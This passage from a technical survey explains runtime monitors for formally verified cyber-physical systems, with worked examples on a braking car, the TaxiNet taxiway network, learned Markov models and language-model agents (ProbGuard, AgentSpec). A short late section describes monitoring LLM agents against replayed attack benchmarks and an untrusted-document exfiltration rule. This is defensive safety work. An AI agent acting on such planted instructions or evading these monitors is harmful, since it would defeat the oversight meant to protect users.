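*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) illustrates this with the equation x′ = x² + x. At x = 2, the rate of change is 2² + 2 = 6, so x rises, reaching 3 after about 0.12 units of time. A step from 2 to 3 therefore fits the model. A step from 2 to 1.9 does not, because no run starting at 2 decreases. A run starting at −0.5 does decrease, since the rate there is −0.25. The example has no clock, so the step from 2 to 3 would fit however long it took. With a clock in the model, the monitor could also reject a rise that was too slow.

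### A monitor for a braking car

The following constructed example uses the steps that Mitsch and Platzer applied to a water tank. A car travels at v metres per second towards a stationary obstacle d metres away. At least every half second, its controller chooses between braking at 5 m/s² and accelerating at 2 m/s². One pass of the loop is:

(a := −5 ∪ (?d ≥ D; a := 2)); t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ 0.5}

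D is the distance the car needs if it accelerates for half a second and then brakes to a stop:

D = 0.5v + 0.25 + (v + 1)²/10

At 20 m/s, D is 54.35 metres. The safety property is d ≥ 0, and the invariant is v² ≤ 10d, which means that the car can still stop in time by braking. (A complete model would need a further option for a car that is standing still.)

To turn ⟨α⟩(x = x⁺) into something a computer can check quickly, the derivation goes through the program piece by piece:

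1. Remove the repetition. If one pass explains the new measurement, so does the repeated program.
2. Replace the choice with "or", and the test ?d ≥ D with the condition d ≥ D.
3. Solve the differential equations. After time t, the speed is v + at and the distance is d − vt − at²/2.
4. The formula now requires some acceleration and some duration to exist. Fill in the recorded command a⁺ and the elapsed time t⁺.

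This leaves plain arithmetic:

(a⁺ = −5 ∨ (a⁺ = 2 ∧ d ≥ D)) ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ 0.5 ∧ v⁺ = v + a⁺t⁺ ∧ d⁺ = d − vt⁺ − a⁺(t⁺)²/2 ∧ v ≥ 0 ∧ v⁺ ≥ 0

Mitsch and Platzer warn that it is easy to make mistakes when writing such a formula by hand. An engineer might see the assignment t := 0 and require t⁺ = 0, although the clock keeps running after the assignment. The condition v ≥ 0 must hold at both the start and the end of the step. KeYmaera X avoids these errors by proving each transformation.

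Suppose the car is 45 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s and brakes for half a second. The model predicts a speed of 17.5 m/s and a distance of 35.625 metres, and the monitor accepts those values. On a wet road where the brakes slow the car at only 3 m/s², the car is still moving at 18.5 m/s at a distance of 35.375 metres. No run of the model produces this state, so the monitor reports a violation.

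### Why watching the safety property is too late

An engineer might prefer to monitor the safety property directly, or the invariant. If the car keeps braking at 3 m/s² and the monitor runs every half second, the three conditions give the alarm at different times:

| What the monitor checks | First alarm | Distance left | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety property, d ≥ 0 | after the impact at 2.9 s | none | 11.4 m/s at impact |
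| Invariant, v² ≤ 10d | 1.0 s | 26.5 m | 17.0 m/s |
| Fit with the model | 0.5 s | 35.4 m | 18.5 m/s |

The safety property becomes false only when the car hits the obstacle. For ordinary software, it may be enough to stop the program at that point and handle the error. Mitsch and Platzer write that in a physical system "there is no way of reverting time and trying something else".

The invariant gives an earlier warning, but once it is false the proof no longer helps, because the proof shows only that the controller keeps the invariant true if it is already true. The invariant also leaves out part of what the proof assumed. After half a second on the wet road, it is still true because a car with the expected brakes could stop from there, but this car doesn't have the expected brakes.

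### What a satisfied monitor guarantees

The correctness theorem in *ModelPlex* applies when engineers have proved A → [α*]S, the real system starts in a state that satisfies A, and every pair of successive measurements satisfies the monitor. It also requires any quantity the model treats as constant to stay constant if the model or the property depends on it. Under these conditions, S and the invariant are both true at the latest measurement.

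Each satisfied check means that some run of α leads from one measurement to the next. Joined end to end, these runs form a single run of α* from the starting state to the present one, and the safety proof covers all such runs. The checks can use the arithmetic formula instead of ⟨α⟩(x = x⁺) because the derivation proves that the former implies the latter.

The theorem covers the moments when the system takes measurements. Between them, a real car could in principle depart from the model and return to it before the next measurement. Mitsch and Platzer note that ruling this out requires a limit on how far the real motion can deviate from the model. The theorem also assumes exact measurements.

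The monitor's program must also account for how computers round decimal numbers. Mitsch and Platzer use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, and accept a comparison only if it is true for the whole interval. Rounding can then cause a false alarm but not a false acceptance. Platzer describes a later tool, VeriPhy, which turns a verified model into machine code and links the two with a chain of proofs.

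### Vetoed commands and physical violations

ModelPlex derives a separate controller monitor from the part of the program before the differential equation, so that software can cancel a bad command before the brakes or engine receive it. For the car, the monitor checks the condition a⁺ = −5 ∨ (a⁺ = 2 ∧ d ≥ D).

If an unverified controller commands the car to accelerate when it is travelling at 20 m/s with 45 metres left, the monitor rejects the command because D is 54.35 metres. A fallback controller brakes instead, and the car stops with 5 metres to spare. After half a second of acceleration, the car would have had 34.75 metres left but needed 44.1 metres to stop.

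The first recoverability theorem of 2018 covers this case. Suppose the invariant is true and the controller monitor rejects a command. If the fallback replaces it with one that the controller model allows, the invariant is still true after the car has moved. The theorem assumes that the rejected command had no physical effect and that the car then moves as the differential equations describe.

The second theorem covers cases where the physics violates the model. Suppose one step fits the model and leads to a state μ, and the next step, from μ to ν, does not fit. By the theorem, if the fallback acts at μ and the physics then follows the model, the invariant is true at the end of the step. But the monitor can detect the violation only at ν. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge this when they introduce the theorem, writing that such violations would be recoverable "in the model" if the fallback acted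 at the start. Their later summary, that the two theorems show how fallback control guarantees safety after a violation, is therefore too strong for physical violations.

On the wet road, the car is already braking at μ, so the fallback would change nothing. At ν, it has 35.4 metres left but needs 57 metres to stop at 3 m/s², so braking alone cannot prevent the collision, even though the alarm comes more than two seconds before the impact.

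To get a guarantee that covers physical deviations, engineers have to allow for them in advance. The 2016 paper does this with a prediction monitor. The monitor checks whether the invariant would stay true under the chosen command until the next control decision, even if the physics deviated from the model by up to a stated amount. If not, the fallback takes over at once.

For example, suppose a command to accelerate at 2 m/s² might produce anything from 1 to 3 m/s². At 20 m/s, the car then needs 56.6 metres to stop instead of 54.35. With 55 metres left, the controller monitor would allow the acceleration and the prediction monitor would not. If the actual acceleration stays within that range, the invariant is still true when the model monitor detects the deviation, so the fallback starts from a state the proof covers. The guarantee does not hold for larger deviations.

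Mitsch and Platzer demonstrated both kinds of violation in a simulation of the water tank. The controller sets the flow every 2 seconds and must keep the level between 0 and 1. At 4 seconds, it chose an unsafe inflow. The controller monitor rejected this choice before any water entered, and the fail-safe action drained the tank. From 12 to 14 seconds, the simulation added an unexpected inflow of 1/20 per second. The model monitor detected this at 14 seconds, after the extra water had raised the level by 0.1. The level stayed safe because the disturbance was small. A controller monitor alone would have missed the disturbance because the commands were correct.

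### Why a real ball violates an exact model

The monitor for the braking car requires v⁺ to equal v + a⁺t⁺ exactly, but no measured speed will match to every decimal place. Platzer shows a more basic version of the problem with a bouncing ball. The model multiplies the ball's speed by a damping coefficient c at each bounce, and the example sets c to 1 to keep the formulas simple. The safety property is that the ball never goes below the ground or above its initial height.

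A ball dropped from 1 metre hits the ground at about 4.4 m/s. In the model, it leaves at the same speed and returns to 1 metre. A real ball with a damping coefficient of 0.8 leaves at about 3.5 m/s and rises to only 64 centimetres. The monitor rejects this bounce because it requires v⁺ = −v at the ground. Platzer notes that real balls violate the monitor even if it allows for measurement uncertainty, because the mistake is in the model. The ball is still safe, since losing energy keeps it further below its initial height.

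Engineers could fix this model by allowing other values of c. A more general remedy in the 2018 paper is to monitor only what the safety proof used. Mitsch and Platzer developed it for differential equations whose solutions have no convenient formula. The monitor checks that the motion stays in a region the proof showed to be safe, rather than comparing it with an exact path.

For the car, this gives a more useful check on the brakes. Braking at exactly 5 m/s² keeps the margin d − v²/10 constant, and the proof requires only that the margin does not shrink. The margin starts at 5 metres. Brakes that achieve 6 m/s² increase it to 6.85 metres after half a second, so the new monitor accepts them, although the exact monitor would raise an alarm. The wet road reduces the margin to 1.15 metres, so the new monitor still reports a violation.

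### Actuator disturbance

A slipping wheel or a sticking valve can make a command's effect differ slightly from the intended one. To allow for this, engineers add a tolerance interval to the model, where the controller chooses a command u and the physics uses an unknown value ũ within Δ of u. The monitor then checks whether some ũ in that interval could have produced the measurements.

If the braking deceleration can be off by 0.5 m/s², half a second of braking from 20 m/s can end at any speed from 17.25 to 17.75 m/s, with about 35.56 to 35.69 metres remaining. But both values must result from the same deceleration. A speed of 17.25 m/s requires the strongest braking, which leaves 35.69 metres. If the car reports 17.25 m/s and 35.56 metres, the monitor rejects the pair even though each value is within its own range.

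The tolerance also makes the safety proof harder, because the invariant must now hold even under the weakest braking the model allows. At 4.5 m/s², the car needs 44.4 metres instead of 40 to stop from 20 m/s. Mitsch and Platzer prove that a satisfied monitor preserves the invariant under these conditions, provided that the invariant does not contain ũ, which nobody can measure. Widening the monitor's limits without repeating the proof would not give this guarantee.

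### Sensor error

With an imperfect sensor, the monitor has a measurement ŷ but not the true value y. Mitsch and Platzer assume that the two differ by at most a known Δ. The monitor checks that some true value within Δ of the previous measurement could have led to some true value within Δ of the new one. The proof must show that the controller is safe for every true value consistent with the measurement.

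Suppose the car's distance sensor may be off by 1 metre in either direction, and it reads 45 metres. The model predicts that the car covers 9.375 metres in half a second of braking. Since both the old and new readings may be off, the monitor has to accept any new reading from 33.625 to 37.625 metres. The weak brakes on the wet road changed the distance by only 0.25 metres in that time, so the distance readings alone would not reveal them in one step. Detecting them would take an accurate speed measurement or a longer series of readings.

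The requirement on the controller is also difficult to meet. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and its sensor reads 41 metres when the true distance is 40. Based on that reading, the true distance could be anywhere from 40 to 42 metres, which is enough to stop in every case. After half a second, the car has slowed to 17.5 m/s and has exactly the 30.625 metres it needs. If the sensor now reads 29.625 metres, then judging from this reading alone, the true distance could be as short as 28.625 metres, which is not enough. The car is in no danger, but the condition that the theorem relies on is false. Mitsch and Platzer regard the design of controllers that meet this condition as a separate research field.

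Using only the last two readings causes another problem, because small errors can add up. After n steps, the true value may have drifted by up to 2Δ(n + 1) from the model's prediction without an alarm. In one example, an aircraft avoids an intruder that flies at a constant speed of 0.5, which a sensor measures to within 0.1. The monitor accepts any change of up to 0.2 between readings. The measured speed starts to drift at time 6, but the monitor reports a violation only at time 8, when the speed changes by more than 0.2 in one step.

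A rolling estimate solves this by keeping a range of true values consistent with all the readings so far. For example, if the speed readings are 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80, the simpler monitor accepts them all because consecutive readings differ by only 0.15. But the first reading limits the true speed to between 0.40 and 0.60, and the second narrows the range to 0.55 to 0.60. The third requires a speed of at least 0.70, so no constant speed explains all three and the monitor raises an alarm. In the car example, the rolling estimate would also rule out the distance of 28.625 metres, because a car that was at least 40 metres away cannot have come that close.

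No monitor of this kind can check whether the sensor stays within Δ at every moment. Mitsch and Platzer assume that sensor fusion, which combines several sensors, has already detected faults and corrected outliers.

### Measured results

In 2016, Mitsch and Platzer derived monitors for existing models of a water tank, cars, trains and a ground robot. With KeYmaera X, the controller monitors for the tank, two car systems and the robot contained between 12 and 163 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators. Evaluation time grows in proportion to a formula's size, so these monitors take little computation. Full model monitors could be much larger. An older version of the prover produced one with 1,111 operators for a cruise control and one with 19,850 for a system that obeys variable speed limits. Mitsch and Platzer derived a prediction monitor only for the water tank, and doing so required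 some manual work.

Sensor error makes the formulas harder to simplify, because the theorem prover has to eliminate the unknown true values. In 2018, Mitsch and Platzer needed about 4 seconds on a laptop-class processor to derive the monitor for a water tank with an imperfect sensor, and about 32 minutes for the robot. They stopped the final simplification of the robot's monitor at a two-minute limit, which left a formula with 10,980 operators. The derivation happens before deployment, so the time it takes does not slow the monitor's response, although a longer formula takes longer to evaluate.

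The 2018 paper also measured error rates, which the experiments on the cruise control, the rover and the drones did not. Mitsch and Platzer injected random actuator disturbances into simulations and recorded which steps really deviated from the model. They generally averaged over 100 runs of 50 steps. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With sensor error, they measured precision as the share of accepted steps that really fitted the model, and recall as the share of fitting steps that the monitor accepted:

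| System with sensor error | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Train control | 1.00 | 0.98 |

For the water tank, about 6% of accepted steps were therefore violations that the monitor had missed, and about 7% of normal steps caused false alarms. The theorem guarantees that the invariant stays true but not that the monitor detects every deviation, so the missed violations do not contradict it. Mitsch and Platzer did not simulate the robot or the road-traffic system. Their only score below 0.9 was for the aircraft, and it comes from five runs of 15 steps. The simulations calculated the physics from the hybrid programs and drew each sensor error independently. A real sensor that drifts, or a real road that differs from the equations in an unforeseen way, could produce quite different rates.

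Researchers have since applied the same logic to more complex vehicles. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) presents ModelPlex as the technique for deriving monitors and gives the example of a car that must keep its position above zero. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* also describes its vehicle with a differential equation in dL. It implicitly assumes that the control signal stays constant while the equation runs. To check that assumption on a real vehicle, a monitor would need to sample the signal between control decisions.

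## What changes when perception or decision-making is learned?

The monitors described so far get their inputs from sensors with known error limits or from an abstraction engine that engineers wrote. Many autonomous systems instead use a neural network to estimate positions from camera images. Nobody can specify what such a network will do with every possible image, so a proof about the rest of the system has to assume something about the network's outputs. Published proofs seldom state these assumptions.

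In operation, a monitor can't check the obvious assumption that every estimate is close to the true value, because the system uses the network only when it has no direct measurement of that value.

### Calculating the assumption

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues leave the network out of the model and calculate which sequences of its outputs keep the rest of the system safe. Their example is TaxiNet, an experimental 24-layer network for steering planes on airport taxiways. It uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the plane's heading angle and distance from the centre line. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

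They divide the system into two parts. M₁ contains the controller and the plane's dynamics, which they model with a finite number of states. M₂ contains the camera and the network, which they do not model. They first check that M₁ is safe if every estimate is correct. Then they let the estimates take any value, as in an unstructured abstraction, and calculate the weakest assumption A that makes M₁ satisfy the safety property P. "Weakest" means that A excludes nothing unnecessarily. With ∥ for two parts running together:

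M₂ ⊨ A if and only if M₁ ∥ M₂ ⊨ P

The calculation has six steps:

1. Add an error state to M₁, which it enters whenever it violates P.
2. Hide every event that the monitor will not receive.
3. Work backwards from the error state. If a state can lead to an error before the next estimate arrives, mark it as an error too, because no estimate can prevent the violation.
4. Build a deterministic machine in which each state stands for all the situations M₁ might be in after the events so far. If any of them is an error, the whole state counts as an error.
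5. Allow all event sequences that M₁ never produces, since they can do no harm.
6. Delete the error state. The remaining machine is A.

In operation, the monitor receives the estimates but not the plane's actual positions, so Păsăreanu and colleagues hide the positions in step 2. A would be exact if the monitor received both. Hiding the positions can make A stricter, because the same estimates may be safe in one situation and unsafe in another, and the monitor then has to reject them in both. For some systems, A would allow no sequence at all.

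### The taxiway monitor, run by hand

In the coarsest version of the model, the plane is left of the line, near it or right of it, and it points left, straight or right. This gives nine possible estimates, but the controller has only three commands:

| Command | Estimates that produce it |
|---|---|
| Go straight | near the line, pointing straight; left of it, pointing right; right of it, pointing left |
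| Turn right | left of the line, pointing left or straight; near it, pointing left |
| Turn left | right of the line, pointing right or straight; near it, pointing right |

M₁ has 99 states, while the monitor has only seven. In the printed model, the plane always starts near the line and pointing straight, and each command has exactly one result. From there the plane can safely reach seven combinations of position and heading, and the monitor has one state for each. The monitor computes where the plane should be from the commands that the estimates have produced.

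Suppose the network's first estimate wrongly places the plane near the line but pointing left. The controller turns right, which takes the plane to the right of the line, pointing right. If the next estimate were "near the line, pointing straight", the controller would go straight and the plane would leave the taxiway. The monitor rejects this estimate before the controller can act on it, because in this state it accepts only the three estimates that produce a left turn.

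In this model, a correct estimate always leads to a safe command, so a rejection means the latest estimate is wrong. An accepted estimate can still be wrong, though. The monitor accepted the first wrong estimate because the plane could still recover from it. It would also accept "left of the line, pointing right" forever while the plane rolled straight along the centre line, because the resulting command is correct.

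All of this depends on the plane moving as the model predicts. A gust might push the plane to the right while the monitor's state still corresponds to the centre. If the network then wrongly estimates that the plane is near the line and pointing left, the monitor accepts the right turn that takes the plane off the taxiway. Gusts can also make the monitor reject a correct estimate. A ModelPlex monitor could check the plane's motion, but it would need position measurements from a source other than TaxiNet.

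Păsăreanu and colleagues also tried dividing the distance more finely. With 101 bands instead of three, M₁ had 92,709 states and the monitor had 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds on a laptop. The monitor therefore stays small enough to run on a plane.

A bigger problem is how often the monitor would interrupt a plane. To estimate this, the researchers measured the network's errors on 11,108 images and added the error rates to a model for PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. They used PRISM to confirm that the monitored plane never violates either safety property. But a rejected estimate ends the run in this model, so a plane that stopped almost immediately would count as safe. The probability of a rejection approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though it rises much more slowly with a more accurate version of the network.

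The reported error rates are high for such a coarse model. When the plane is left of the line, the network classifies it as near the line 68% of the time. Multiplying the reported probabilities gives roughly an 8% chance that the monitor rejects one of the first two estimates. With a network like this, the guarantee would hold, but the plane would rarely reach the end of the taxiway.

The method also produces requirements for testing the network before deployment, when engineers know the true position in each image. For a plane that is right of the line and pointing right, any of the three estimates that produce a left turn is acceptable. This requirement is easier to meet than one that demands a correct estimate every time. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner uses such conditions to help work out what to require of the network.

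### Data that no longer match the training data

The PRISM probabilities depend on how often the network makes mistakes, but the taxiway monitor's guarantee does not. The probabilities apply only if the images in operation follow the same distribution as the 11,108 test images, an assumption that Li and colleagues call "no distribution shift".

Many statistical guarantees for neural networks assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the test data. One common method, conformal prediction, uses a network's past errors to set limits on its future ones. Suppose a network's distance estimate was within 1 metre of the truth for 950 of 1,000 test images. Conformal prediction would then give an error limit of about 1 metre for a new image, with a probability of about 95%. If all the test images show dry taxiways, this limit is unreliable in the rain. Li and colleagues use conformal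 prediction as their example of a guarantee that engineers can no longer trust after the distribution shifts.

A monitor for this assumption has to collect many images and compare them statistically with the training data. A single press of the accelerator can violate an assumption about a driver, but a single unusual image does not prove a shift, because such images also occur in the original distribution. If 30% of the training images are dark, a window of 200 independent images should contain about 60 dark ones, and chance alone will rarely take the count below 47 or above 73. A count of 100 would be strong evidence of a shift.

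Such a test takes time to collect evidence, and a monitor that repeats it often enough will eventually raise a false alarm. Consecutive video frames look very similar, so 200 of them provide much less evidence than 200 separate photographs. The test also detects changes in the images, not in the network's errors, and counting those errors requires knowing the true positions.

A shift may also be harmless. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland et al., 2021) points out that an unusual image of a stop sign does not show how far a guarantee against collisions has become invalid. It therefore builds a separate monitor for each assumption in a safety proof.

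### Combining confidence in several assumptions

Each of these monitors outputs a confidence, an estimate of the probability that its assumption holds. A monitor is well calibrated if, among all the times it outputs 0.8, the assumption holds about 80% of the time. Few monitors are well calibrated without adjustment, so Ruchkin and colleagues correct the outputs using a validation dataset. The correction is reliable only if operating conditions resemble that dataset, so it again relies on the assumption about distribution shift.

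If a proof needs two assumptions, the simplest way to combine their monitors is to multiply the monitors' confidences, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Averaging would be misleading, because 0.9 and 0.1 average to 0.5 even though the probability that both assumptions hold can't exceed 0.1. Ruchkin and colleagues prove limits on the error of both methods, and the limit for averaging is never below 0.5. The proofs cover only two assumptions and require, among other conditions, a form of independence between them.

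Multiplication is exact for independent assumptions and calibrated monitors. If two assumptions each hold with probability 0.9, the probability that both hold could be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9, depending on how they are related, while the product is 0.81. When the same fog tends to break both, the true figure is closer to 0.9 and the product is too cautious. When they tend to fail at different times, the product is slightly too high. (Ruchkin and colleagues describe independence as conservative "unless the assumptions share a cause of violations", which appears to be the wrong way round for the product.)

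The proof guarantees safety whenever the assumptions hold, so the probability of safety is at least as high as the probability that the assumptions hold. If a monitor's confidence in the assumptions is not too high, it can therefore also serve as a conservative estimate of the probability of safety. But if the system often stays safe after an assumption fails, the monitor will raise many unnecessary alarms. In the two case studies, the system remained safe in 18% and 6% of the cases where the assumptions were false.

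Both case studies used neural controllers in simulation. An underpowered car had to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps, and an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline. One monitor estimated whether the system was in a situation the proof covered. The other tested whether the system's recent motion fitted the verified dynamics, which an unexpectedly steep hill or a stuck fin could violate. The table scores how well each monitor predicted safety, as the probability that a randomly chosen safe case receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing would score 0.5.

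| Monitor | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Situation covered by the proof | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Motion fits the dynamics | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The product predicted safety better than either monitor alone, but only slightly better for the underwater vehicle. It was also overconfident at times. When Ruchkin and colleagues sorted its outputs into ten ranges, it overstated the probability of safety by about 18 percentage points in the worst range in both studies. Adjusting the monitors to be more cautious corrected the overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but not for the car, where outputs above 0.9 became even less cautious. The researchers suggest that future work treat such a monitor as an early warning rather than a definitive judgment of safety.

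### Learning the monitor's model

A system's true state is hidden in operation but available in a simulator. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated runs to learn how the hidden state changes over time and what a sensor reports in each state. In one of its examples, a plane approaches a runway that vehicles are crossing, and the monitor receives only noisy observations of the vehicles' positions.

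The monitor uses a learned interval hidden Markov model. An ordinary hidden Markov model gives the probability of each step from one hidden state to the next, and of each observation. The interval version gives a lower and an upper limit for the probability of each step, to show how uncertain the learned value is. The monitor uses the observations so far to calculate the highest probability, within those limits, of a safety violation in a set number of steps.

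The limits change as simulated runs arrive. Suppose the current limits for one step are 0.1 and 0.5, and the method gives them the same weight as 20 observations. The simulation then visits the state 100 times and takes this step 30 times. The new limits are:

- lower: (20 × 0.1 + 30) / 120 ≈ 0.27
- upper: (20 × 0.5 + 30) / 120 ≈ 0.33

If the new data conflict with the old limits, the method gives the old limits less weight so they can change faster. It also looks for sequences of observations whose risk is still very uncertain and runs more simulations of similar situations.

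Skurka and colleagues prove that if the learned model has the same states as the real system, the limits converge to the true probabilities as the number of samples tends to infinity. The monitor then converges to the best possible one, which is still limited by the information in the observations. They also show that the monitor never gives a lower risk than the best possible monitor, provided that the true probabilities lie within the limits.

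Neither result establishes how many samples are enough. In the example above, a standard 95% confidence interval for 30 steps in 100 visits is about 0.21 to 0.39. The learned limits are much narrower, so the true value could easily be outside them, and the monitor could then underestimate the risk.

In the experiments, the interval model seldom underestimated the risk. On a benchmark with two robots, it almost always overestimated the risk, while an ordinary hidden Markov model underestimated it for almost half of the observation sequences. The interval model also followed the best possible monitor more closely than two methods that learned to predict risk directly from observations, although one of those was designed for systems without random behaviour. The main exception was a version of snakes and ladders in which the learner did not receive all the state variables. The interval model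 significantly underestimated some risks in that case, and the convergence proof does not apply to it.

The largest problems remain unsolved. The computation for one airport model with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours. Skurka and colleagues draw no firm conclusions about the largest models because every method they tried produced results far from the best possible monitor.

This monitor predicts violations of the safety property itself. It does not check a verification assumption, because there is no prior safety proof. Its predictions depend on the assumption that the simulator behaves like the real system, which is not monitored.

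### Agents built on language models

In the examples so far, a network estimated the state or applied a control policy within a fixed design. A language-model agent uses text generated by a large language model to choose its own actions, such as calling a software tool or moving a robot. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes how researchers apply model checking to such agents. Each state in the checked model contains the agent's task, its memory and the tools it has called, and each action is a transition between states. The properties being checked refer to statements such as "authenticated" or "budget exceeded".

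One approach in the survey treats the language model as a non-deterministic oracle. In the unstructured version of this abstraction, the oracle may return any answer at any time. A proof then needs no assumption about the answers, so a monitor has none to check. The proof still needs assumptions about the tools and the software that carries out the actions. If engineers exclude some answers to make the proof succeed, a monitor can check whether the real language model gives those answers.

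The alternative is to learn a model from recorded runs. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Engineers choose a few true-or-false statements to describe a state, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". The program counts how often the agent moves from one combination of true and false values to another and turns the counts into probabilities. It adds one to the count of every physically possible move so that a move missing from the recordings does not get a probability of zero.

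During operation, the monitor uses PRISM's calculations to find the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state. If this falls below a threshold, it either stops the agent or adds a warning to the text that the language model receives. Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe | Tasks completed |
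|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented most unsafe behaviour but also most of the useful work. Warnings were a better compromise, but they still left about one task in seven unsafe.

The probabilities have a formal error bound only if the program has learned from enough runs. Wang and colleagues calculate that, for household tasks, the strongest bound needs between 530 and about 100,000 runs to limit the error to 0.1 with 95% confidence. They used 30 runs per task, and they say their experiments test whether the monitor is useful and do not certify the model.

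They also tested the method on Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. With a threshold of 0.7, the monitor gave its earliest warning, 38.66 seconds before a collision, but it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms and gave warnings between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation.

Even with enough runs, the bound assumes that the next step depends only on the current combination of statements. In Wang and colleagues' example, the agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, and the third statement is whether that time limit has passed. An agent that left one minute ago is therefore in the same state as one that left nine minutes ago, and gets the same predicted risk. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a coarse abstraction can make the estimates inaccurate in this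 way, and that the bound does not cover such errors.

ProbGuard monitors the agent's predicted safety but not whether the Markov chain still describes the agent. If a developer replaced the language model with a newer version, the old probabilities might be wrong and ProbGuard would not detect it. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) partly addresses this problem. It also fits a Markov chain to an agent's traces, but adds statistical tests of how well the chain fits and gives ranges for the uncertain values. Repeating these tests on new traces would check whether the chain still describes the agent.

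Most current safeguards for tool-using agents enforce rules without a prior proof. AgentSpec, which Wang and colleagues use for comparison, checks each action against handwritten rules for the task. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replays recorded attacks from two security benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC, and checks them against rules about sequences of actions. These systems perform runtime verification, but they don't check assumptions behind a proof, so an alarm means only that the agent has broken a rule.

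The study's main finding is that a monitor's value depends as much on what the trace contains as on how expressive the monitor's specification language is. This also applies to monitors of assumptions. For example, suppose a rule forbids an agent to send files to an address it found in an untrusted document. If the trace contains the address but not its source, no monitor can check the rule, however expressive its language.

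In their research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a way to connect such agents to formal proofs. Foundation models are large, general-purpose networks, including language models. Each learned component would have a contract that lists the conditions it needs, such as sensor quality or a maximum delay, and the properties its outputs should have. Engineers would verify the rest of the system against the contract and generate monitors for its conditions. If they replaced the component, they might only have to show that the new one meets the same contract.

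Zheng and colleagues note that not every verified property can be turned into a monitor, because some depend on hidden physical states or on the future. A contract that required TaxiNet's estimates to be accurate would have this problem. The requirement that Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated avoids it because it refers only to the sequence of estimates, which the monitor receives in full.

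## What does it mean when the monitor raises no alarm?

If the monitor has raised no alarm, the events of this run so far, as the sensors reported them, form a sequence that the environment model allows. In that case, the model checker has already explored everything the agent could do in response. Ferrando and colleagues wrote in 2021 that as long as the monitor finds no violation, "we will know that the real system is holding to our expectations", which is true only in this narrow sense.

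If the monitor has raised no alarm, a verified safety property has not failed so far, and it can't fail while the environment keeps to the model. But the next event may be one that the model excludes. The absence of an alarm shows even less about the cruise control's property, which requires the car to keep returning to a point where it believes that it is safe or that it is braking. No finite run can show whether the car will always do so. An hour without an alarm shows only that the car is still in the conditions for which the model checker proved the property.

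Even this conclusion depends on three premises:

1. The reported events match what happened. Suppose the rover's mast controller reports the position in its last command instead of measuring the real one. After `control_mast(open)`, it sends `mast(open)` even if the mast has jammed, and the monitor accepts the event.
2. The monitor accepts only sequences that the model checker's environment can generate. Otherwise, the agent can reach an unexplored state without an alarm.
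3. The monitor checks every assumption that the proof needs. The delivery robot's monitor did not check the robot's reaction distance, and it was silent before some of the collisions.

Silence is also weaker evidence when the specification forbids less. A monitor generated from the unstructured abstraction accepts the listed beliefs in every combination and order, so it would raise no alarm whatever the driver did. A year of such silence provides no evidence about how drivers behave, though the proof is no weaker, because it covers all those inputs.

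### What the model cannot describe

Suppose a lorry is following the cruise-control car too closely. The car in front slows down, the abstraction engine withdraws `safe`, the agent brakes, and the lorry hits the cruise-control car from behind. The monitor receives `−safe` and `brake`, which the specification allows. None of the four statements in the model concerns traffic behind the car, so no constraint on them could rule out the lorry. Engineers would have to add a belief such as `clear_behind` and a sensor to support it.

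A monitor can reject an event that is missing from the specification, such as the action `maintain_speed`. But some component has to generate the event first, and the abstraction engine is not programmed to report lorries.

The monitor can also miss a perception error. If a camera reads a 50 sign as 80, `at_speed_limit` arrives when the car reaches 80. The events come in the usual order, so the monitor accepts them while the car breaks the speed limit. A second source, such as a digital map, would reveal the error unless the map had the same mistake.

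Some problems develop without a violation. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists signs that a robot's safety margins are shrinking, including repeated replanning, tasks that take longer and frequent interventions by a safety filter. In the cruise control, `safe` might disappear and return ten times a minute because the car keeps getting too close to the one in front. The trace expression accepts this pattern for as long as it lasts.

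### Verdicts that can never come

Whether silence is evidence also depends on what the monitor is able to report. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define three verdicts for a temporal formula and a finite trace:

- **False** (violated): no continuation of the trace satisfies the formula.
- **True** (satisfied): every continuation satisfies it.
- **Inconclusive** (not yet decided): some continuations satisfy it and others don't.

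They argue that having only the verdicts "true" and "false" would be misleading. Their example is a rule that nothing bad may happen before a program calls its initialisation function. If neither event has occurred yet, "true" would hide that a violation may still come, and "false" would report one that hasn't happened.

The four rules below show which of the two final verdicts a monitor can ever reach:

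| Rule | Can it report "satisfied"? | Can it report "violated"? |
|---|---|---|
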